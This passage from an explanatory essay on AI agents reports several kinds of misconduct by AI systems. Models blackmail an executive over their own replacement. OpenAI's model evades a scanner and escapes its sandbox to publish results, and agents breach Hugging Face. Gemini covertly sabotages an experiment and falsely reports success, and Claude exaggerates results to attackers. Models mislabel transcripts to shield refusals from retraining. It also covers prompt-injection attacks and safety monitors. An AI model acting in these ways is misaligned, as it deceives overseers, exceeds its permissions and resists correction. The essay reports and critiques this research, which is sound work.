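- If they counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours.
- If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview.

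None of the three figures extends the series, and METR had added no later model to its chart by early September. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an October reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, describes the plot as ending with Mythos in May. METR says it publishes a horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. The gap since May is therefore stronger evidence about the test than about whether models have stopped improving.

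### Too few long tasks

Problems at the top of the range had been visible for some time. During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four on the original suite. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the suite's tasks fell in that range. In a comment on another critique, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

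The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which reduced the uncertainty in the estimates. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and by February METR (2026) was already calling it "nearly saturated", meaning the best models pass too many of its tasks to be told apart.

METR's main defence is that errors in the horizons are correlated. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model that can attempt them will look better, so the rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. This is a good answer to doubts about the trend since 2019, which covers tasks from seconds to hours. It is a weaker answer to doubts about the recent acceleration, because only the newest models can do the longest tasks, so mistakes about those tasks affect their results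 most.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with comparing horizons, which is METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated this relationship from the data, difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but if they are right, some of the rapid early progress on the chart was easier than it looks, and the later progress is more impressive by comparison.

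### Mostly software

METR's tasks are mainly in software. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, using results from existing tests. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at reading the screen. A two-hour horizon in software is therefore little guide to whether a model can book a flight. METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, so critics who expected the trend to be limited to software were probably wrong, at least in the areas it checked.

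Within software, the tasks are tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, rarely involve other people, and can usually be completed despite a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Witkin points out that none of the models in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that this result should have been the headline. METR replies that performance on the messier half had been improving at a similar rate, with no sign of levelling off. Witkin's figure is also from early 2025, and today's models are much stronger. METR accepts his more general point that success on tidy tasks overstates what a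 model could do in an office.

### Half the time is not reliably

METR says that a 50% horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. In its January note, METR wrote that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon considerably. In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the gap was more than tenfold. The formula also gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is too unreliable to use. METR says that measuring 99% reliability would require around 300 varied tasks at each length, with errors in fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every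 model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest point to estimate, and it argues that the choice makes little difference to the trend. In the original data, 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. The 50% horizon is therefore reasonable for measuring how fast models are improving, but it is the wrong measure for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a refund system, because that decision depends on how often the agent fails now.

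Running an agent again after it fails often doesn't help. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the time, an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that has failed once at a task will therefore probably fail at it again. This consistency is somewhat useful to users who can find out beforehand which tasks an agent is good at, but a new task might be one the agent usually completes or one it usually fails.

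Zhao also warns that the curve compares different tasks and shouldn't be read as a record of what happens during a run. Some analysts had noticed that success falls off more slowly than it would if agents had a fixed chance of failing in each hour of work, and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape.

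If an agent had a 5% chance of failing in each hour of half its tasks, and a 50% chance in each hour of the other half, it would complete 72.5% of one-hour tasks and about 44% of four-hour tasks. Someone who treated all the tasks as alike would infer from these figures that the chance of failure falls from 27.5% in the first hour to an average of about 15% an hour over the next three, although it never changes within any task. METR's curve alone therefore can't show whether errors compound as an agent works.

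### Whose hours?

The human completion times are the weakest part of the method because many are estimates. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks in the larger suite and relied on expert judgement instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

To estimate how wrong these figures might be, METR compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task rated at eight hours could easily take two. The tasks with the longest estimates are also likely to be overestimated, because errors in that direction often put them among the longest. Adjusting for this noise cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about twelve hours to seven hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the adjustment is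 very uncertain.

Witkin thinks even the measured times are too long. METR found most of its testers through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for the fastest, so a tester who didn't expect to win the bonus could earn more by taking longer. The testers were also unfamiliar with the work. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own coding jobs as the engineers who maintained the code. So if an agent completes a task that takes a contractor five hours, a regular employee might need only one hour for the same task.

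METR largely accepts this last point. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also argues that even if all the task times were too long by a factor of ten, the horizons would still be growing at the same rate. Witkin answers that the times may not all be wrong by the same factor. If expertise saves a lot of time on long tasks and very little on short ones, the times for long tasks will be more inflated, and progress will look faster than it was.

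He is right about the direction of the error, but it probably does less damage than he suggests. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 320, which is about six and a half doublings in 32 months, or one every five months. If Opus 4.5's figure were five times too long and GPT-4's were exactly right, the horizon would still have grown from 3.5 minutes to 64, which is more than four doublings, or one about every eight months. An error that large would change a forecast by years. METR makes a similar argument based on the enormous range of task lengths, but concedes that uncertain times for the longest tasks could have distorted its estimate of the acceleration in 2025.

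Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers in training, since solutions to some of the tasks are public. When METR recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of the larger suite that is public, most changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at the kind of optimisation problem that a few of them involve, but under either explanation a handful of tasks accounts for several hours of the model's horizon.

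Witkin's conclusion that the chart "cannot be saved" seems too strong. The evidence that horizons have grown rapidly since 2019 holds up even if the errors are fairly large, but the estimate for any single model since late 2025 is accurate to little better than an order of magnitude.

### An exhibit in two arguments

Despite these problems, the chart became one of the best-known pictures in the debate about AI. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". According to Nguyen and Fithian, the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They also cite the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped persuade governments to take climate change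 seriously. They credit it with helping build support for slowing AI development, including from Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

People use the same graph of rising task length to argue about jobs and about control. Witkin found that those who shared it often implied that AI would soon replace many office workers, that AI threatened human survival, or both. The original paper encourages both readings. It predicts that, if the trend continues and applies to real work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. It also gives potential dangers as a reason for measuring autonomy, including AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control.

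The chart supports only the claim that models can do longer tasks than before, which is one step in each argument. The argument about jobs also depends on employers finding the work good enough and cheap enough to replace people. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The argument about control also requires some reason to think agents will take unsanctioned actions, and a horizon measures only whether they can finish a task.

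Forecasters who extend the line have to add their own assumptions. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a model that predicts when AI could take over coding. METR points out in its January note that changing one of the model's assumptions, about how quickly growth in the horizon will speed up, can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.

METR uses time horizons as one piece of evidence about loss of control. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on what the model could do, because METR thinks limited ability is still the more important barrier to catastrophe with current models. It expects what models try to do to matter more as they become more capable.

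## Why does acting over many steps raise concerns that answering questions does not?

A model's time horizon doesn't explain why a long job might be riskier than a short answer from the same model. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, took up that question just before the first popular agents appeared. They avoided a strict definition of an agent and instead named four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

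- Underspecification: the operator gives the system a goal without saying how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: the system's actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: the system acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another, or looks a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A student with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. With a more agentic system, the student provides only the topic and no longer chooses the papers. They contrast this system with a factory robot, which may run for months without an operator but stays inside the factory and affects only the product it makes. They call such a robot autonomous but not an agent, so running unattended is not enough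 to cause the concerns they have in mind.

### Errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If it corrects none of its mistakes, its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it corrects nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

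| Steps | No repair | 90% of mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If a chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong, the other 99 are still good. But when an agent carries out a chain of actions, one mistake can spoil everything after it. If a shop's agent confuses two customers at step 3, by step 20 it may have refunded the wrong one and closed the complaint.

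Real mistakes don't follow this pattern. They cluster on hard tasks, many do no lasting harm, and a coding agent often gets a second chance because a failed test reveals the problem. For the reasons Zhao gives, we can't tell from METR's data how much errors compound. But the figures in the right-hand column depend entirely on the agent noticing its mistakes, and there is some evidence about whether agents do.

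*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Each agent did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each attempt they asked the agent how confident it was.

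A confidence score can match an agent's overall success rate, and it can separate the agent's successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help find the failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Judging confidence at the end of a task is different from catching a mistake halfway through, but these results suggest that a 90% repair rate should be demonstrated rather than assumed.

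The agents were also inconsistent. On the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use, a task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Average scores were modest for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These scores seem to contradict Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. METR's tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, and a model's attempts are unlikely to have different outcomes when a task is far too easy or far too hard for it.

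Most agents handled tool failures well, but some models succeeded less often when a request was reworded without changing its meaning ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"). Over two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and almost not at all on the research tasks.

Reliability may improve as ability does, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and the newest models did break the airline's rules less often. Two sets of tasks, each with a single harness, are also a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. Still, the most common violation in the airline tests was charging or refunding the wrong amount, a mistake that a shop would care about.

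### Actions take effect before anyone checks them

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They think coding assistants became popular despite their faults because a programmer looks at the code before using it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) points out that without that check, an agent can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website.

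Restoring the human check takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review lasts more than eight hours, longer than the six-hour run at the shop. People therefore look for ways to check less, but each of the obvious shortcuts has a weakness.

An agent's closing report can be wrong, so reading only that report is an unreliable shortcut for checking its work. In the two-week trial behind *Agents of Chaos*, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 AI researchers worked with agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed it had not.

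Another shortcut is to require approval only for risky steps. Many safety controls work this way, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about the company's internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and a security scanner blocked it. The model then got around the scanner through a series of small steps. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the overall result.

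OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the entire run, can stop it, and alerts the user. When the company replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The low severity was partly luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

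Businesses have long let software act without review, and much of what an agent does can be undone. For example, a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file in seconds. These are strong reasons to worry less about coding agents that work on a copy of the code, but weak ones for agents that send emails or payments. The danger depends more on whether any step is irreversible than on how many steps an agent takes, although a longer run gives it more chances to take an irreversible one.

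### Agents read text written by strangers

An agent that handles complaints has to read text that anyone can write. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so if a complaint contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the model may obey it. Willison named this attack "prompt injection" in 2022.

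Instructions planted in the text a model reads can manipulate both chatbots and agents. A manipulated chatbot usually gives a misleading answer, but an agent can carry out the instructions with whatever permissions it has. A long run also exposes the agent to more text from more people.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, but the best new attack the testers devised for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Newer models resist attacks better, but tests can overstate how well their defences work. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues from several AI companies and universities examined 12 published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original tests. When the researchers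 adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

Some security specialists would call this an ordinary problem and solve it by limiting what the agent can do. Willison advises against combining access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out in one agent. An agent with only two of these can't leak data to an attacker in this way. But a complaints agent needs all three, because it reads a stranger's message, looks up the order and replies. The shop can make it safer by having a person approve each reply, but then it gives up most of the labour savings it hoped for.

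### Obstacles in the way of a goal

When a chatbot can't do what a user asks, the conversation usually stops there. An agent keeps trying other approaches, which is normally what its user wants. The concern is that some of those approaches bypass a limit that somebody set on purpose.

During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. It was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI said earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

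This is useful evidence because nobody designed the test to provoke bad behaviour. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it doesn't say how often such things happened. The model also needn't have had a goal of its own, since it had received two conflicting instructions and followed one. Forgetting may play a part in other cases. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer.

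#### The blackmail study

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025 is the best-known test of a stronger claim, that a model will knowingly do harm to protect its goal. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In the most famous version, the model learns from the emails that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair.

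*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

In the study, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, which was rare when neither was present. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced blackmail but didn't end it. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

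That last result is some evidence that the model was not merely playing along with an obvious game, but what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

#### Is the scenario too contrived?

In July 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published a critique of this whole line of research, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which compares it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced exciting anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

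Summerfield and colleagues say that research on scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has little theory behind it, and attracts exaggerated interpretations. They object especially to the blackmail scenario because its designers removed the model's other ways of meeting its goal and put it under strong pressure. The scenario shows that a model can produce blackmail when it has no other option, but not how likely it is to do so in ordinary use.

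They also suspect that much of the apparent threat comes from sinister cover stories. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it then learns that another is better. If the choice is instead between finishing a task and shutting itself down, the same wavering looks like a threat to humanity. They compare the model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how he behaves at home.

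The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that if a model tried to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, he defended the scenario by saying that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His co-author Evan Hubinger replied that the study had put its caveats "front-and-centre". Sören Mindermann, another author, said the institute's criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest, which the critique acknowledges.

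The two sides were partly arguing about different purposes. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". It worked, since the story came up in Congress. It also encouraged readings like that of law professor Salib, who wrote that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage and even murder to avoid replacement. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher who studies AI tests, told Transformer that frightening demonstrations are a valid tactic but that people should judge them separately from scientific benchmarks. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne calls the critique's core recommendations hard to argue against.

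The critics seem right that we can learn almost nothing from the 96% figure about how often a deployed agent would blackmail someone. Their objection is weaker against the more modest claim that models which normally refuse harmful requests in conversation may behave differently once they have tools and a goal.

#### Why the models did it

Anthropic later found some support for that claim in its own training methods. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. They concluded that it arose mainly because Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but it didn't carry over reliably to an agent.

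They think that without suitable training, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a science-fiction AI might. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This partly supports the critics' comparison with an actor, but it offers little reassurance to someone who employs the agent, because a model that treats its work as fiction can still send the email.

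Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with more of these examples. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test.

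A model that scores near zero on a well-known test for misbehavior may still misbehave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can stop the tested behavior without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and scored near zero on blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way.

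#### Newer results

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search for new failures. In one scenario, set in a fictional AI laboratory, the project leader has overruled the agent's objection to an experiment that would alter a model's capacity for introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so covertly in 11. In one run it made the training job load a file full of zeros, then reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly.

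Of the other 11 models, each run 20 times, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and it did so once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or halted the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario until it produced failures in some models, so they warn against using the figures to rank developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

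Another of their experiments addresses the complaint about control conditions. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when the prompt said that "non-compliant" answers would be used to train the refusals out of future models, and 17% of the time when the prompt said the opposite. The transcripts and correct answers were identical, so the stated consequence must have made the difference. But each model gave only a single answer, so the best-controlled of these experiments doesn't test long-running action.

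*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed case, although two Claude models often declined to help with the research.

Low rates need careful reading too. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one fairly old open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same conflicts in several forms, from a multiple-choice question to a mailbox that it had to search. They split the rate of harmful action into two parts:

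harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

If an agent gets far enough to choose whether to do harm in 20% of runs, and chooses harm in half of those, its harmful-action rate is 10%. An agent that always reaches that choice and refuses nine times out of ten has the same rate, but is much safer. In the mailbox tests, the model's rate was low mostly because many runs never reached the choice. A more capable agent with the same preferences would reach it more often, so its rate of harm could rise.

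Jaipersaud and Creager also found that the model took harmful action more often when it acted through a tool instead of answering in words, but less often when it had to discover the conflict for itself. So agency had mixed effects, at least in this model. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that such experiments are too unrealistic to show what models tend to do, and recommends tracking real incidents as well.

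### Many agents at once

Suppose two rival shops each tell an agent to set prices that maximise profit. If both agents learn that the other shop matches every price cut, both may keep prices high. No one told them to form a cartel, and each agent is doing what its owner asked.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures among AI agents into conflict, collusion, and miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. It also lists conditions that make these failures more likely, such as networks through which failures spread and groups of agents that behave in ways no member would alone.

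One of its case studies is the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Economists found that in areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only where all the stations had apparently adopted the software. They had to infer adoption from pricing patterns, and the software was much simpler than a language model. The result is still some of the best evidence that automated systems can raise prices together without anyone instructing them to.

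OpenAI's contest entry shows how one agent's action can spread to others. The company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries credited it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival's model that a third company was testing on the same contest. The method was harmless, but a harmful one could presumably have spread in the same way.

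Cartels and panics existed long before AI, and regulators already deal with collusion on prices. But competition law often looks for an agreement between people, and AI agents may collude without one. Adding agents can also make a system safer, as when one monitors another, but this depends on whether they make different mistakes. Two copies of the same model will probably miss many of the same things.

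### Who is responsible?

If the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the model's developer can blame the shop for giving the agent access to the money, the shop can blame the company that built the harness, and that company can blame the model. The manager didn't choose the refund, and the developer has never heard of the shop. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work that uses the term "responsibility gap" for the distance between engineers and the consequences of what they build.

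Some critics object to calling AI systems agents because doing so attributes to the machine decisions that people made when they built and deployed it. Chan and colleagues agree that responsibility stays with people, and compare them to an employer, whom a court can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. But they think that denying that software can act as an agent would make it harder to notice when people are giving up control.

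When an AI system causes harm, courts can sometimes settle who is responsible by holding one party liable. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was easy in one respect, because the airline controlled its website and the chatbot had only given information. When an agent takes a thousand steps through other companies' systems, more parties could be held responsible, and the agent may do something that none of them could reasonably have foreseen.

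It can also be unclear whose side an agent should take. In another of the 2026 experiments by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing start-up asks an agent to alter company records and hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, after the founder had told it to stop, it emailed the investors from his laptop to warn them. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit both behaviours and call for the model to refuse. A chatbot that suspected fraud could refuse or give bad advice, but it could not contact the investors.

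### The case for building fewer agents

Several groups of researchers have used these concerns to argue that some agents should not exist. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, make this argument about what they call long-term planning agents, which developers train to maximise reward over a long period.

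Their argument builds on the older one about subgoals. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to secure its reward by preventing people from interfering with it. Testing wouldn't help much, because the agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would be dangerous. They therefore want governments to ban developers from building long-term planning agents above some level of ability, and to control the resources needed to make them.

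In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it concluded that it was being tested, which gives some support to the worry about testing. The premise about long-term reward is more doubtful for current systems. Because developers train models on tasks lasting a week at most, some safety researchers expect the models to grab short-term rewards rather than pursue ambitious plans over years. Cheating on tests, which METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, is consistent with that expectation. This argument will become weaker as training tasks grow longer.

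*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on superintelligence. It considers values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and argues that most of the risks grow as people hand over control. In one of its examples, from 1980, American warning systems falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by comparing the alert with other sources.

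They oppose systems that can write and run new code beyond the constraints their developers set, and recommend keeping people in control of less autonomous systems. But coding agents are built to write and run code, so this rule depends on whether the constraints hold. In OpenAI's contest test, the constraints held for about an hour.

Bengio has also proposed an alternative to agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would develop theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include the degree of uncertainty in their output. The system would have no goals of its own and no lasting plans. Researchers could use it to speed up science, or to estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm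 and block the action if the risk is too high.

A model that reliably answers "what should I do next?" becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a harness that carries out its answers. The safety of the design therefore depends on people choosing not to do this, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do it. The proposal to use such a system as a check on other agents avoids part of this problem, because it accepts that agents will exist. But it requires a model that can predict the consequences of actions well enough to judge them, and nobody has yet demonstrated one at the level of a frontier model.

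## What have agents done outside their instructions, and how did the debate respond?

Until mid-2025, most of the evidence that agents might do harm came from experiments. Since then, customers, companies and governments have reported many real cases. Some were accidents, in which a mistake by the agent or the people who set it up caused harm that nobody wanted. Others were misuse or unsanctioned actions. These categories overlap, and people often disagree about a case because it fits more than one.

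### The first cases, in 2025

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin made this public by posting screenshots. The agent had told him the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

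Most people class this as an accident, because the deletion served no purpose and the agent had the access it needed. It was also unsanctioned, since Lemkin had forbidden changes. Many headlines repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a model's account of itself is poor evidence of what went wrong.

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had misused Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. That figure does not measure how much of the work succeeded, and Anthropic said that Claude had often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes invented them. China rejected the accusation, and several security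 specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

The following month, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had acted without authorisation, including by trying to mine cryptocurrency, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This case attracted much less attention than the other two, although it was the closest to what safety researchers had warned about.

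### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that "an autonomous AI agent" had broken into its systems, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

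The models had been taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and other agents reaching the internet from places that should have had no connection. The people who handled the later security incident did not grasp the significance of this.
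- **4 to 8 July:** Heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it, which also wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. Agents soon set up a new board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system.
- **13 to 19 July:** Agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.
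- **19 to 21 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day.

OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. However, agents copied some of the private test data stored on Hugging Face into a public dataset.

#### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' records. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. Most ran on an unreleased internal research model. In a shorter account of the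 findings, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

In the test, each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

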